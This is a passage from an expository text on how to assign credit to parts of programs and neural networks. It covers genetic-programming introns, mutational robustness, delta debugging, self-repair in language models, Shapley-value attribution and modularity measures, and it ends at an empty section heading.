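Some components survive removal because they are inactive. Programs in genetic programming often contain introns, a term borrowed from genetics for code with no effect on the result. Wilson and Kaur (2013), in *How Santa Fe Ants Evolve*, use the term for code that never runs. Their programs steer an artificial ant along a trail of food with 600 units of energy, using instructions to move, turn, or check for food ahead. Suppose one program contains this rule:

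if food is ahead: (if food is ahead: move; otherwise: turn left); otherwise: turn right

The ant hasn't moved between the two checks, so the second check always finds food and "turn left" never runs. Wilson and Kaur avoid the problem by analysing the sequence of executed instructions instead of the program's text.

A record of executed instructions still includes code that runs without achieving anything. For example, a left turn followed immediately by a right turn uses two units of energy and leaves the ant facing the same way. Deleting both turns could improve the score, but deleting only one sends the ant in the wrong direction, so each turn would look necessary if tested alone. Removing parts one at a time can thus credit useless code, as well as fail to credit useful code when parts are redundant.

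Inactive code is a large part of bloat, the tendency of evolved programs to grow without a matching gain in fitness. One likely cause is that padding protects useful code, as in Rosca's theorem. Another is that adding an instruction is often harmless, while deleting one may break something, so surviving changes tend to lengthen the program.

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made random edits to the low-level instructions of a short sorting program and kept every variant that still passed the tests, without selecting for better performance. Over 250 rounds of edits, the programs became longer and the share of further edits they could tolerate rose. The share still rose slightly when the researchers rejected variants longer than the original, so added length doesn't explain all of the increase.

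### Random edits to ordinary software

Software written by people also tolerates many random changes. Schulte and colleagues randomly copied, deleted or swapped statements or low-level instructions in 22 programs. They edited only code that the tests executed, since edits to other code would not affect the test results. On average, 36.8% of a program's edited versions still passed every test, and the lowest figure for any of the 22 programs was 21.2%.

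Poor tests explain part of this result. The share of edits that passed was 43.7% for ordinary production software, where the tests ran well under half of the code on average. It was 29.8% for benchmark programs with thousands of tests each, and 26.7% for simple sorting programs whose tests covered every statement. When the only test for one sorting program was that it run without crashing, 84.8% of edits passed.

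An examination of 35 edits that left the same sorting program passing its usual tests showed that all 35 edited versions still sorted correctly.

| Effect of the edit | Number |
|---|---|
| Different spacing in the output | 12 |
| Change to internal variables that didn't matter | 10 |
| Extra or redundant computation | 6 |
| Equivalent or redundant condition | 3 |
| Different way of returning from a function | 2 |
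| Change to unreachable code | 1 |
| Loss of an optimisation | 1 |

The 36.8% figure includes edits that copy or swap statements, so it doesn't mean that a third of the code is useless. Copying a statement removes nothing, and swapping two statements may only change the order in which two necessary steps run. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) also found that edited programs can execute differently and still produce equivalent results.

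An edit that passes the tests can also change behaviour they don't cover. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each that passed the existing tests. For eight of the programs, at least one variant also passed a withheld test that the buggy original failed. Likewise, an ablation that leaves the score unchanged may alter behaviour that the score doesn't measure.

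### Reducing a patch to what it needs

Evolved software patches often contain edits that the repair doesn't need. Delta debugging, a method Andreas Zeller developed in the late 1990s to isolate the cause of a failure, can remove them. It tries discarding large groups of edits first, then smaller groups when that fails. GenProg, an early system that repaired programs with genetic programming, used delta debugging to shorten its patches.

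Suppose a patch has eight edits, and the repair needs edits 3 and 6. The search below omits some of the failed attempts.

| Edits applied | Does the program pass? |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | No |
| 5 to 8 | No |
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, or 7 and 8 | No |
| 3 to 8 | Yes, so discard 1 and 2 |
| 3 to 6 | Yes, so discard 7 and 8 |
| 3, 5 and 6 | Yes, so discard 4 |
| 3 and 6 | Yes, so discard 5 |
| 3 alone, or 6 alone | No |

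Neither half works alone because the two necessary edits are in different halves. The search makes progress once it tries discarding a quarter of the edits at a time.

Each test starts from the edits that remain, so the method avoids the worst mistake of separate ablations. In the three-part program, it might discard A because the score stays at 60, and then be unable to discard B, leaving B and C as a working program. If it had tried B first, it would have left A and C. A part in the minimal set is therefore needed alongside the others in that set, but a part left out may still have been useful in the original program.

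The set is minimal only in the sense that removing any single edit causes failure, so a smaller set may exist. For instance, the ant's left and right turns could both remain in the set if the search never removed them together. For a program with a numerical score, the investigator must also decide how large a drop counts as failure, and a loose threshold can let many small losses add up.

### Self-repair in language models

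Ablating part of a language model often causes later layers to change their outputs in a way that offsets the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable token. The direct effect of a layer is the amount that its output adds to the answer's logit. For most prompts and layers, ablating the layer lowered the logit by less than the direct effect. One would expect it to fall by at least that much, because ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers.

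McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to two changes. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

An earlier explanation for backup heads in GPT-2 was dropout, a training method that switches off units at random and so favours networks that work without them. Chinchilla also shows self-repair, and DeepMind trained it without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout, although dropout could still strengthen the effect in other models. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself might occasionally break a component and so favour networks that can work without it.

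Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads, ordinary text and several model families. They found that self-repair was common but incomplete on average, and that it varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it overcompensated, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

They found that some of the repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor before ablation and S′ the divisor after it, a head with no other layers after it changes the logit by

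(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Removing the head removes its whole contribution, but the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, without any other component taking over the head's role.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they caution that this is only a rough guide. They also describe the figure as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity. How often the rescaling divisor shrinks also depends on the value that replaces the head's output. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank on 100% of tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with the mean and 90.66% with a value from other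 text.

Another part of the repair comes from components that were opposing the ablated one. Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons out of thousands often account for much of this effect, and that these neurons differ between prompts. In one model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens.

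They also propose a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines a draft answer contained in its input. If one head doesn't do its job, the signal that the job is needed remains in the residual stream, and a later head can respond to it. In support of the hypothesis, GPT-2's backup heads began copying names when given the input that the main name movers normally receive. Against it, some basic types of head don't seem to have substitutes, although the evidence for that is anecdotal.

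Work from 2026 puts more emphasis on opposition between components in the intact network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this existing balance accounts for much apparent self-repair. On GPT-2's name sentences, all seven heads that fit its proposed law are counterweights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing, one by one, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier in the text. Opposition from later heads fell almost to zero, and backup heads contributed more. Cutting only the direct connections from the ten heads to selected backups was not enough to trigger the backup response.

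Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that when networks ran normally, each layer in five of seven model families tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. This pattern was absent early in training and developed later. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote something similar itself, especially early in the network. They caution that removing a layer's contribution entirely puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the next layer's response to the removal may have a separate cause. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

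Backup and released opposition can produce the same small drop, but the head deserves different credit in each case. If a head adds 1 and a later neuron always cancels 0.7 of it, the head's net contribution is 0.3, and ablation measures it correctly. If the head adds 1 and an inactive backup supplies 0.7 only after the ablation, the drop is also 0.3, but the head was responsible for the whole 1 in the intact network. Checking what the later components were doing before the ablation can distinguish the two cases.

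### Damage to shared parts

A drop in score shows that the program relied on the component for those inputs and with that replacement. It doesn't show that the component does the specific job being tested, because many jobs may depend on it. In the three-part program, C only formats and prints the answer, but removing it loses all 60 points. In the Chinchilla model, ablating early layers had large effects on the answer even though those layers directly added almost nothing to its logit. An investigator who tested only factual questions might conclude that an early layer stores facts, when it could be preparing information that every task uses.

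It helps to test how each removal affects the program's other tasks, as the Avida experiment did. Of the 35 instructions necessary for EQU, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions and 3 for copying the program. These two groups may overlap, so between 10 and 13 instructions were necessary only for EQU. The shared instructions still deserve some credit for EQU, which evolved by building on the simpler functions.

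If removing a component doesn't lower the score, the component may be inactive, or another may have replaced it. Removing further components can help distinguish these cases. In the three-part program, removing A lowers the score by 60 points once B is gone, whereas removing an inactive part would still have no effect.

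## Removing components in combination: the Shapley value

The three-part program scores 60 if it has C and at least one of A and B. Removing one part at a time gives C all the credit. The Shapley value also counts what each part adds when other parts are missing.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in the early 1950s as a way to divide a joint reward among the members of a group. Here, the members are the parts of a program and the reward is the program's score.

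### Averaging over every order

Suppose we build the three-part program from nothing and credit each part with the change in score when we add it. We can add the parts in six different orders.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 0 |
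| Average | 10 | 10 | 40 |

A part's Shapley value is its average over all the orders, so A and B get 10 each and C gets 40. An equivalent formula for a program with n parts uses subsets instead of orders:

φ_i = (1/n) × Σ [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)] / k(S)

Here φ_i is the value of part i, and f(S) is the score when only the parts in S are present. The sum covers every subset S of the other parts, and k(S) is the number of those subsets that are the same size as S. Adding A changes the score only when S contains C alone, and then it raises the score by 60. Two subsets have that size, {B} and {C}, so A's value is 1/3 × 60/2 = 10.

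The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing the score that has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the full program's score minus the score with every part removed, which is 0 here.
- Null part: a part that never changes the score, whatever else is present, gets 0.
- Symmetry: two parts that always add the same amount, such as A and B, get equal values.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two others, such as the scores on two tests, each part's value is the sum of its values for the two.

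*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) adapts the original proof to neural networks. The proof breaks the score into bonuses, each of which counts only when every part in a particular group is present. In the three-part program, the group of A and C has a bonus of 60, and so does the group of B and C. The group of all three has a bonus of −60, which cancels the double counting when A, B and C are all present. The first three properties require each bonus to be split equally among the parts in its group, and additivity lets us add up each part's shares. A therefore gets 60/2 − 60/3 = 10, and C gets 60/2 + 60/2 − 60/3 = 40.

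Of the four questions about a part, the Shapley value answers only the one about its share of the score. It doesn't show whether the part is necessary. A gets 10 without being necessary, but in a program that needs all six of its parts to score 60, each part also gets 10. The value doesn't show whether a part is sufficient either, since C gets 40 but scores 0 alone. And because the average covers only subsets of this program, we can't use it to predict whether A would help a different program.

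### Lesions in evolved controllers

Much of the early work on networks came from researchers interested in brains, who call damage to a neuron or brain area a lesion. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) note in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* that most lesion studies in biology had disabled one element at a time, often with little visible effect.

In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin tried to learn more from combined lesions, though not yet with the Shapley value. Their algorithm gives each neuron a weight, adds up the weights of the intact neurons, and predicts performance from the total using a curve that never falls. It adjusts the weights and the curve until the predictions fit a sample of lesion experiments.

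The first test of the new algorithm used a ten-neuron network built by hand to contain redundancy. Lesioning one neuron at a time missed three redundant neurons. Another common method, correlating each neuron's activity with performance, gave high credit to a neuron that had no effect. The new algorithm learned from 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions, and its predictions on a test set of 230 combinations had a correlation of 0.998 with the real results.

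The next test used three networks evolved to control simulated agents that foraged and navigated. Each contained a "command neuron", which switches the agent between modes of behaviour, and the algorithm gave it a high weight. The correlations were again above 0.99.

However, even perfect predictions don't determine how much credit each part deserves. In the three-part program, weights of 1, 1 and 2 for A, B and C reproduce all eight scores if the curve rises from 0 to 60 between totals of 2 and 3. Weights of 2, 2 and 3 also reproduce them if the curve rises between 4 and 5 instead. C has half the total weight in the first case and three-sevenths in the second.

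The Shapley value doesn't have this problem, because the eight scores fully determine it. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues made it the basis of multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004). They used the method on a model of a nervous system and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of real nervous systems.

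Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared the Shapley value with single lesions on a small network they had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Disabling neuron 0 made almost no difference, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Disabling the neuron also removes that connection, so the neuron seems to do harm only when it keeps running without the connection.

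Across 1,000 random orderings, neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of any neuron. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results. But nobody knew the right ranking for this network in advance, so the disagreement between the two methods alone can't show which is correct. The network does play about as well when only neuron 0 is removed, but the combined lesions show that the neuron matters a great deal once others are missing.

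### Sampling instead of trying everything

A program with n parts has 2ⁿ subsets, so testing them all takes 8 evaluations for three parts and about a million for twenty. HERO can therefore test every combination only when a batch has few edits. For larger programs, researchers sample random orderings of the parts. Each ordering takes about n evaluations and gives one measurement for every part.

The typical error in a part's estimated value is σ/√t, where t is the number of orderings sampled and σ is the standard deviation of the part's contribution across orderings. A contributes 60 in one ordering out of six and 0 in the rest, so σ is about 22. After 100 random orderings, the estimate of A's value, which is 10, is typically off by about 2.2. Halving that error takes 400 orderings.

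Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier. Each filter scans an image for one pattern. To remove a filter, they replaced its output with its mean output. They used two shortcuts to reduce the computation.

The first shortcut is truncation. Starting from the full network, they removed filters in a random order until accuracy fell below a threshold, then assumed the remaining filters contributed nothing. Removing about 10% of the filters at random was enough to ruin the network's accuracy, so truncation skipped roughly 90% of the evaluations.

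The second treats the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing which slot machines to keep playing. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to find the 100 most important filters, which doesn't require an accurate value for every filter. Their algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each filter and continues to sample only those whose range includes the current 100th-highest value. The half-width of the range is

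√(2 ln(2/δ) v/t) + (7/3) ln(2/δ)/(t − 1)

where v is the variance observed so far and δ is the accepted chance of error. On SqueezeNet, a network with 2,976 filters that classifies faces by gender, this took 8.7% as many samples as ordinary sampling and gave nearly the same ranking.

With δ at 0.05, however, it takes about 86,000 samples for the second term alone to fall to their tolerance of 0.0001. They report about 3,000 iterations for Inception-v3, which is far too few for the formula to guarantee the top 100.

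Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values gave better evidence. Inception-v3's accuracy fell from 74% to 38% without the top 10 and to 8% without the top 20, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. For each of four image classes, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values for that class also reduced recognition of it more than removing the filters ranked highest by single ablation. On SqueezeNet, removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on the faces of black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, measured on photographs that were not used to choose the filters.

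### Experts and pixels

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applies multi-perturbation analysis to more kinds of network. The smallest networks classify handwritten digits using a hidden layer of 200 neurons. When training penalised large weights, removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance. Without the penalty, accuracy fell only to 50%, which suggests that the penalty makes the network rely on fewer neurons.

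The largest model is Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight alternative MLPs, called experts, and uses two of them for each token. Estimating Shapley values for the 256 experts from 1,000 orderings took just under nine days on one GPU. A single expert in the first layer stood out on every type of task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, whereas removing the other seven in that layer together made little difference.

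Dixit and colleagues then used values from simple arithmetic tasks to choose which experts to remove before testing the model on school maths problems, where it normally scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-valued experts lowered accuracy by 14%. Removing just one high-valued expert lowered it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. This is a fairly strong test because the values came from different tasks. But Dixit and colleagues don't compare the ranking with one based on single removals, which would have taken about a thousandth as many evaluations.

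The method can also value a filter separately for each pixel of an image, since the subtraction and averaging work pixel by pixel. In a face generator with 1,987 filters, these values revealed groups of filters that affected particular features. Removing a group associated with brown hair made the generated people blond, and removing one associated with teeth turned open smiles into closed ones. Evidently, other filters can supply an alternative even when the filters for a feature are clearly identifiable.

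### Interaction indices

A single Shapley value can't distinguish a redundant part from an essential one with a small share, as in the comparison between A and the six-part program. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions don't show which neurons overlap or depend on each other.

The Shapley interaction index measures this for pairs of parts. It takes the interaction formula used earlier for A and B and averages it over the subsets of the remaining parts:

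I_ij = 1/(n − 1) × Σ [f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S)] / k(S)

Here S and k(S) cover only subsets that leave out both i and j. The interaction between A and B is −60 with C present and 0 without it, so their index is −30. The interaction between A and C is 0 with B present and 60 without it, so their index is +30. The negative index shows that A and B are substitutes, which can't be seen from their individual values of 10 each.

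Fakhar and Hilgetag analyzed pairs of elements in the Space Invaders network and found a few in which damaging one element disrupted performance and then damaging the other restored it. Neuroscientists have seen the same thing in brains and call it the Sprague effect.

However, the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of parts. Mixtral's experts form 32,640 pairs, and Inception-v3's filters form about 148 million. The index can also hide the influence of a third part, just as a single part's Shapley value hides the influence of a second part. The index of +30 for A and C is an average of interactions of 60 and 0, and no experiment on the program gives an interaction of 30.

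### Predicting the effect of many removals

Another approach is to find a simple formula that predicts the output when several components are missing. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call this component modelling. Their method, COAR, gives each component a fixed weight and predicts the output as the sum of the remaining components' weights plus a constant.

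To find the weights for one image, COAR ablates a random set of components, records the output, and repeats this with tens of thousands of other sets. The output is usually the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. Linear regression then fits the weights to the results. Shah and colleagues tested the formula on new random sets of components and averaged the correlation between predicted and actual outputs over many examples.

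| Network | Components | Ablations used for fitting | Share ablated each time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 | 200,000 | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 100,000 | 2.5% | 0.66 |

On ResNet-50, adding up the effects of single ablations gave a correlation of only 0.34. The squared correlation is the share of the variation that a linear prediction can explain, which is about 42% for COAR and 12% for single ablations. Testing components in combination therefore explains much more, but still leaves over half of the variation unexplained. Some of that may be due to limited data, since 100,000 ablations isn't many for fitting 22,720 weights. The rest would come from interactions between components, which a sum of fixed weights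 can't represent.

The formula's predictions can also correlate highly with the real scores without the formula describing how the components work together. Fitting it to all eight subsets of the three-part program gives A and B weights of 15 each and C a weight of 45, with a constant of −15. The predictions have a correlation of 0.86 with the real scores. But the formula predicts 30 for C alone, which scores 0, and the weights don't show that A and B can substitute for each other.

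The weights can still be useful for choosing what to remove. Shah and colleagues used them to find eight filters in ResNet-50. Removing these filters cut accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving overall accuracy. This tests the weights more directly than a correlation does, because it checks a prediction about specific filters by removing them.

### What the average depends on

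The four properties make the Shapley value a fair way to divide a score, but they don't make it a causal effect. Each difference in the average comes from an intervention, removing a part and rerunning the program, but the average itself may not match the result of any intervention. In the three-part program, the parts have Shapley values of 10 or 40, but adding or removing one part changes the score by either 0 or 60.

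Fakhar and Hilgetag's defence is that interventions separate causes from things that merely vary together, and that parts interact too much for single interventions to be reliable. This is a good argument for combined removals, but it doesn't favour one way of averaging the results over another. The same eight scores give credits of 10, 10 and 40 with Shapley's weighting and 15, 15 and 45 with linear regression. The choice depends on whether the credits have to add up to the total, as they do when the aim is to divide the score.

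Most of the subsets in the average are also broken programs that would never occur in use. Five of the eight versions of the three-part program score 0, and Inception-v3 fails once about a tenth of its filters are removed. These cases barely affect the ranking, because adding one filter to a broken network usually doesn't improve its performance, which is the basis for Ghorbani and Zou's truncation. A filter's value therefore depends mostly on networks with up to about 1,700 filters missing. These networks still differ greatly from the intact one, and the values that replace the missing filters may also introduce false information.

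Damaged programs can still reveal redundancy, because if A and B do the same job, removing A has no effect until B is gone. COAR ablates only 2.5% to 10% of the components at a time, which keeps the network closer to its intact state. COAR's weights are therefore more relevant to the network's normal behavior, but the method could miss a backup that takes over only after heavier damage.

Finally, the credit depends on how the investigator divides the program. Suppose C consists of two functions, one that formats the answer and one that prints it, and the program needs both. If we treat them as separate parts, each gets 25, so C's total rises from 40 to 50. A and B drop from 10 to 5 each, even though the program hasn't changed. Shah and colleagues note that a complex model often has several valid divisions, from whole attention blocks down to single parameters. The four properties don't determine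 which one to use.

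## Modularity: dividing a program into parts

Every method so far starts from a list of parts, and the choice of list affects how much credit each part gets. Modules, which are groups of components that work closely together and depend little on the rest of the program, would give a good reason to prefer one list over another. But a program can be modular in its connections or in its functions, and the two kinds of module don't always match.

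### Newman's Q

The most widely used measure of modular connections is Q, named after the physicist Mark Newman. It treats the program as a graph, with a node for each component and an edge for each connection. Given a proposed division into groups, Q is the share of edges that lie inside the groups minus the share we would expect if the edges were rewired at random and every node kept its number of edges. In the form used by *Fuzzy Overlapping Community Quality Metrics* (2015), it is a sum over the groups:

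Q = Σ [e_c/m − (d_c/2m)²]

Here m is the number of edges in the network, e_c is the number inside group c, and d_c is the number of edge ends attached to the group's nodes. The network has 2m edge ends, so a randomly placed edge has both ends in group c with probability of about (d_c/2m)².

Two triangles joined by one edge form a network with seven edges. Each triangle has three edges inside it and seven of the 14 edge ends, so dividing the network into the two triangles gives a Q of 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Other divisions of the network score lower.

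| Division | Q |
|---|---|
| Each triangle is a group | 0.357 |
| The same, but with one of the two joining nodes moved to the other group | 0.122 |
| All six nodes in one group | 0 |
| Every node in its own group | −0.173 |

A network's modularity usually means the highest Q of any way of dividing it. Checking every division takes too long for a large network, so Newman's *Modularity and community structure in networks* (2006) rewrites Q in terms of the eigenvectors of a matrix.

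Networks with a Q of about 0.3 to 0.4 tend to have clear groups. But *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) reports that the highest Q usually increases with network size, and that random networks can have a very high Q by chance. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) describes a version of Q for comparing networks, which is rescaled using the average for random networks and the maximum possible value.

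Fortunato and Barthélemy showed in *Resolution limit in community detection* that maximising Q can also miss small modules, even obvious ones. Suppose ten triangles form a ring, with one edge between each triangle and the next. Treating each triangle as a group gives a Q of 0.65, but merging them into five neighbouring pairs gives 0.675. Maximising Q would keep two joined triangles separate if they were the whole network, but edges elsewhere can cause it to merge them.

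### Why evolution produces modules

A task with separate subtasks isn't enough to make evolution produce modules. In simulations with a constant goal, networks usually end up non-modular. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* notes that even a network that starts out modular soon gains connections that raise its fitness and make it less modular.

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon found that networks can evolve modules when the goal keeps changing between tasks that share subtasks. One of their problems uses a simple retina with four pixels on the left and four on the right, where certain patterns count as objects. One goal is to report whether there are objects on both sides, and another is to report whether there is an object on either side. Both require recognising left and right objects, and they differ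 only in how they combine the answers. When the goal kept switching between the two, networks evolved a module for each side and adapted to each switch by rewiring the connections between modules.

Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeatedly changing the goal guides the population towards networks that are only a few mutations from a good solution to each goal, and that these networks tend to be modular. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) found a similar effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly, and used it to suggest why changing goals can also speed up evolution.

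Changing goals don't always produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* alternated the targets of simulated gene networks and found no increase in modularity for any combination of parameters. Changing goals may not be necessary either. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that modules evolve when a network has to gain new patterns of activity while keeping its old ones.

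In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the goal constant and penalised connections instead. They evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations to recognise objects on both sides of the retina. In 50 trials they selected for performance alone, and in another 50 they also selected for a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Connection cost affected selection only a quarter of the time.

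| Result | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials where the best split separates left inputs from right | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with nodes that solve the left and right subtasks perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of patterns answered correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
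| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

Adding a penalty for connection length improved performance, perhaps because networks with fewer connections have fewer settings to get right. Penalizing the number of connections instead also produced modules. Making mutations ten times more likely to remove a connection than to add one did not produce them, so modularity seems to depend on selection for fewer or shorter connections.

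The faster adaptation is harder to credit to modularity. Clune and colleagues kept the connection cost in place after changing the goal, and the modular networks also had fewer connections. Either could have helped. Hierarchy may also have contributed. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that connection costs also arrange modules into a hierarchy, and that hierarchy improves adaptability even after controlling for modularity.

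The split that maximises the modularity score Q doesn't always divide a network by function. In 44% of the trials with a connection cost, it failed to separate the left inputs from the right. The connection cost also raised Q on a problem with no separate subtasks, where the network had to report whether any four pixels were on, so high modularity can result from the connection cost alone.

### Clusters of weights in trained networks

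Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules in networks trained to classify images. They gave each edge the absolute value of its weight and used a clustering algorithm to split each network into 12 groups. To judge the split, they used the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ W_c/V_c

W_c is the total weight of the edges that leave group c, and V_c is the total weight of the edges attached to the group's neurons, with internal edges counted twice. A lower n-cut means the groups are better separated. If every edge has a weight of 1, the two joined triangles have an n-cut of 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. Moving one of the joining nodes to the other group raises the n-cut to 0.7.

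A network with a few large weights and many small ones can have clusters by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks too. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions, the difference must come from how the weights are arranged, because shuffling doesn't change their sizes.

Large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions. Results for smaller networks depended on the training method. Dropout made simple fully connected networks more clusterable than their shuffled versions. A mid-sized network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs usually wasn't more clusterable than its shuffled versions unless the researchers combined dropout with pruning, which removes small weights.

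Filan and colleagues tested whether clusters of neurons handle separate subtasks by training networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version the digits were the same and the network had to name them. In the other they could differ, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. The addition task allows some neurons to process the left digit while others process the right. Networks trained to add were more clusterable than the others when measured relative to their own shuffled versions, but not in absolute terms, so the evidence that clusters follow subtasks is mixed.

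A network can also be more modular than shuffled versions of itself and still lack clean boundaries for dividing credit. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) used the same measure and found that every network trained on the Fashion-MNIST images of clothing had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffled versions, but it still describes its trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

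### When connections and functions come apart

Learned weight masks can show which weights a network uses for a particular subtask, whereas the n-cut depends only on the weights and can't show what a cluster does. The researcher freezes a trained network's weights, then trains a mask that switches individual weights on or off so that the remaining ones perform one subtask as well as possible. If the masks for two subtasks keep different weights, the subtasks seem to use different parts of the network. Csordás and colleagues used this approach in 2021 to measure functional modularity.

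Training a mask can produce a subnetwork that performs well even when the network's weights are random. The training is itself a search, so the subnetwork may do the subtask in a way the full network never does. One safeguard is to check that masks perform much better on the trained network than on a random one.

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) used masks to test whether separate connections lead to separate functions. They built a network from two subnetworks of 100 neurons, and each subnetwork receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network must output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each subnetwork can therefore specialise in its own digit, because the only information it needs from the other is whether the other's digit is odd or even.

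The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the subnetworks that are present. For this design,

Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p)

so Q is 0 when every connection is present and approaches 0.5, the maximum for two equal groups, as the connections disappear.

They measured a subnetwork's specialisation as (own − other)/(own + other), where "own" is its score for the digit it receives and "other" is its score for the other digit. They obtained these scores in three ways:

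- Masks: train a mask that keeps 5% of the whole network's weights to recognise a digit, and count the share of those weights in the subnetwork.
- Retraining: pass the subnetwork's output through five neurons, and retrain only the final connections to recognise the digit.
- Correlation: keep the digit the same, change the other one, and measure how similar the subnetwork's activity remains.

The five-neuron limit is there because retraining the connections from all 100 neurons gave excellent results even when the subnetwork's own weights were random. Being able to read a digit from a subnetwork's activity therefore doesn't show that the subnetwork has learned to recognise it.

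| Connections each way, out of 10,000 | Q | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,760 | 0.35 | Little or none |
| About 1,100 | 0.40 | Starts to rise substantially by the mask measure |
| 100 | 0.49 | Starts to rise by the other two measures |
| 1 | 0.4999 | High by all three measures |

These networks can have a Q of 0.35, almost the same as the two joined triangles, with almost no specialisation. They are small and were tested on one artificial task, so the thresholds may not apply to other networks or tasks. But one clear case is enough to show that separate connections don't guarantee separate functions.

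Forcing a network to form clusters doesn't guarantee that the clusters will have meaningful roles. Filan and colleagues increased clusterability with little loss of accuracy in simple networks, but *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that enforcing clusterability reduces accuracy and leaves the modules without meaningful roles. The paper's method makes groups of neurons compete for inputs during training, so that each group's activity becomes correlated with certain classes of input. To show that a group is responsible for recognising a class, one would still need to remove the group and check whether recognition of that class suffers most.

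### Dividing activations into features

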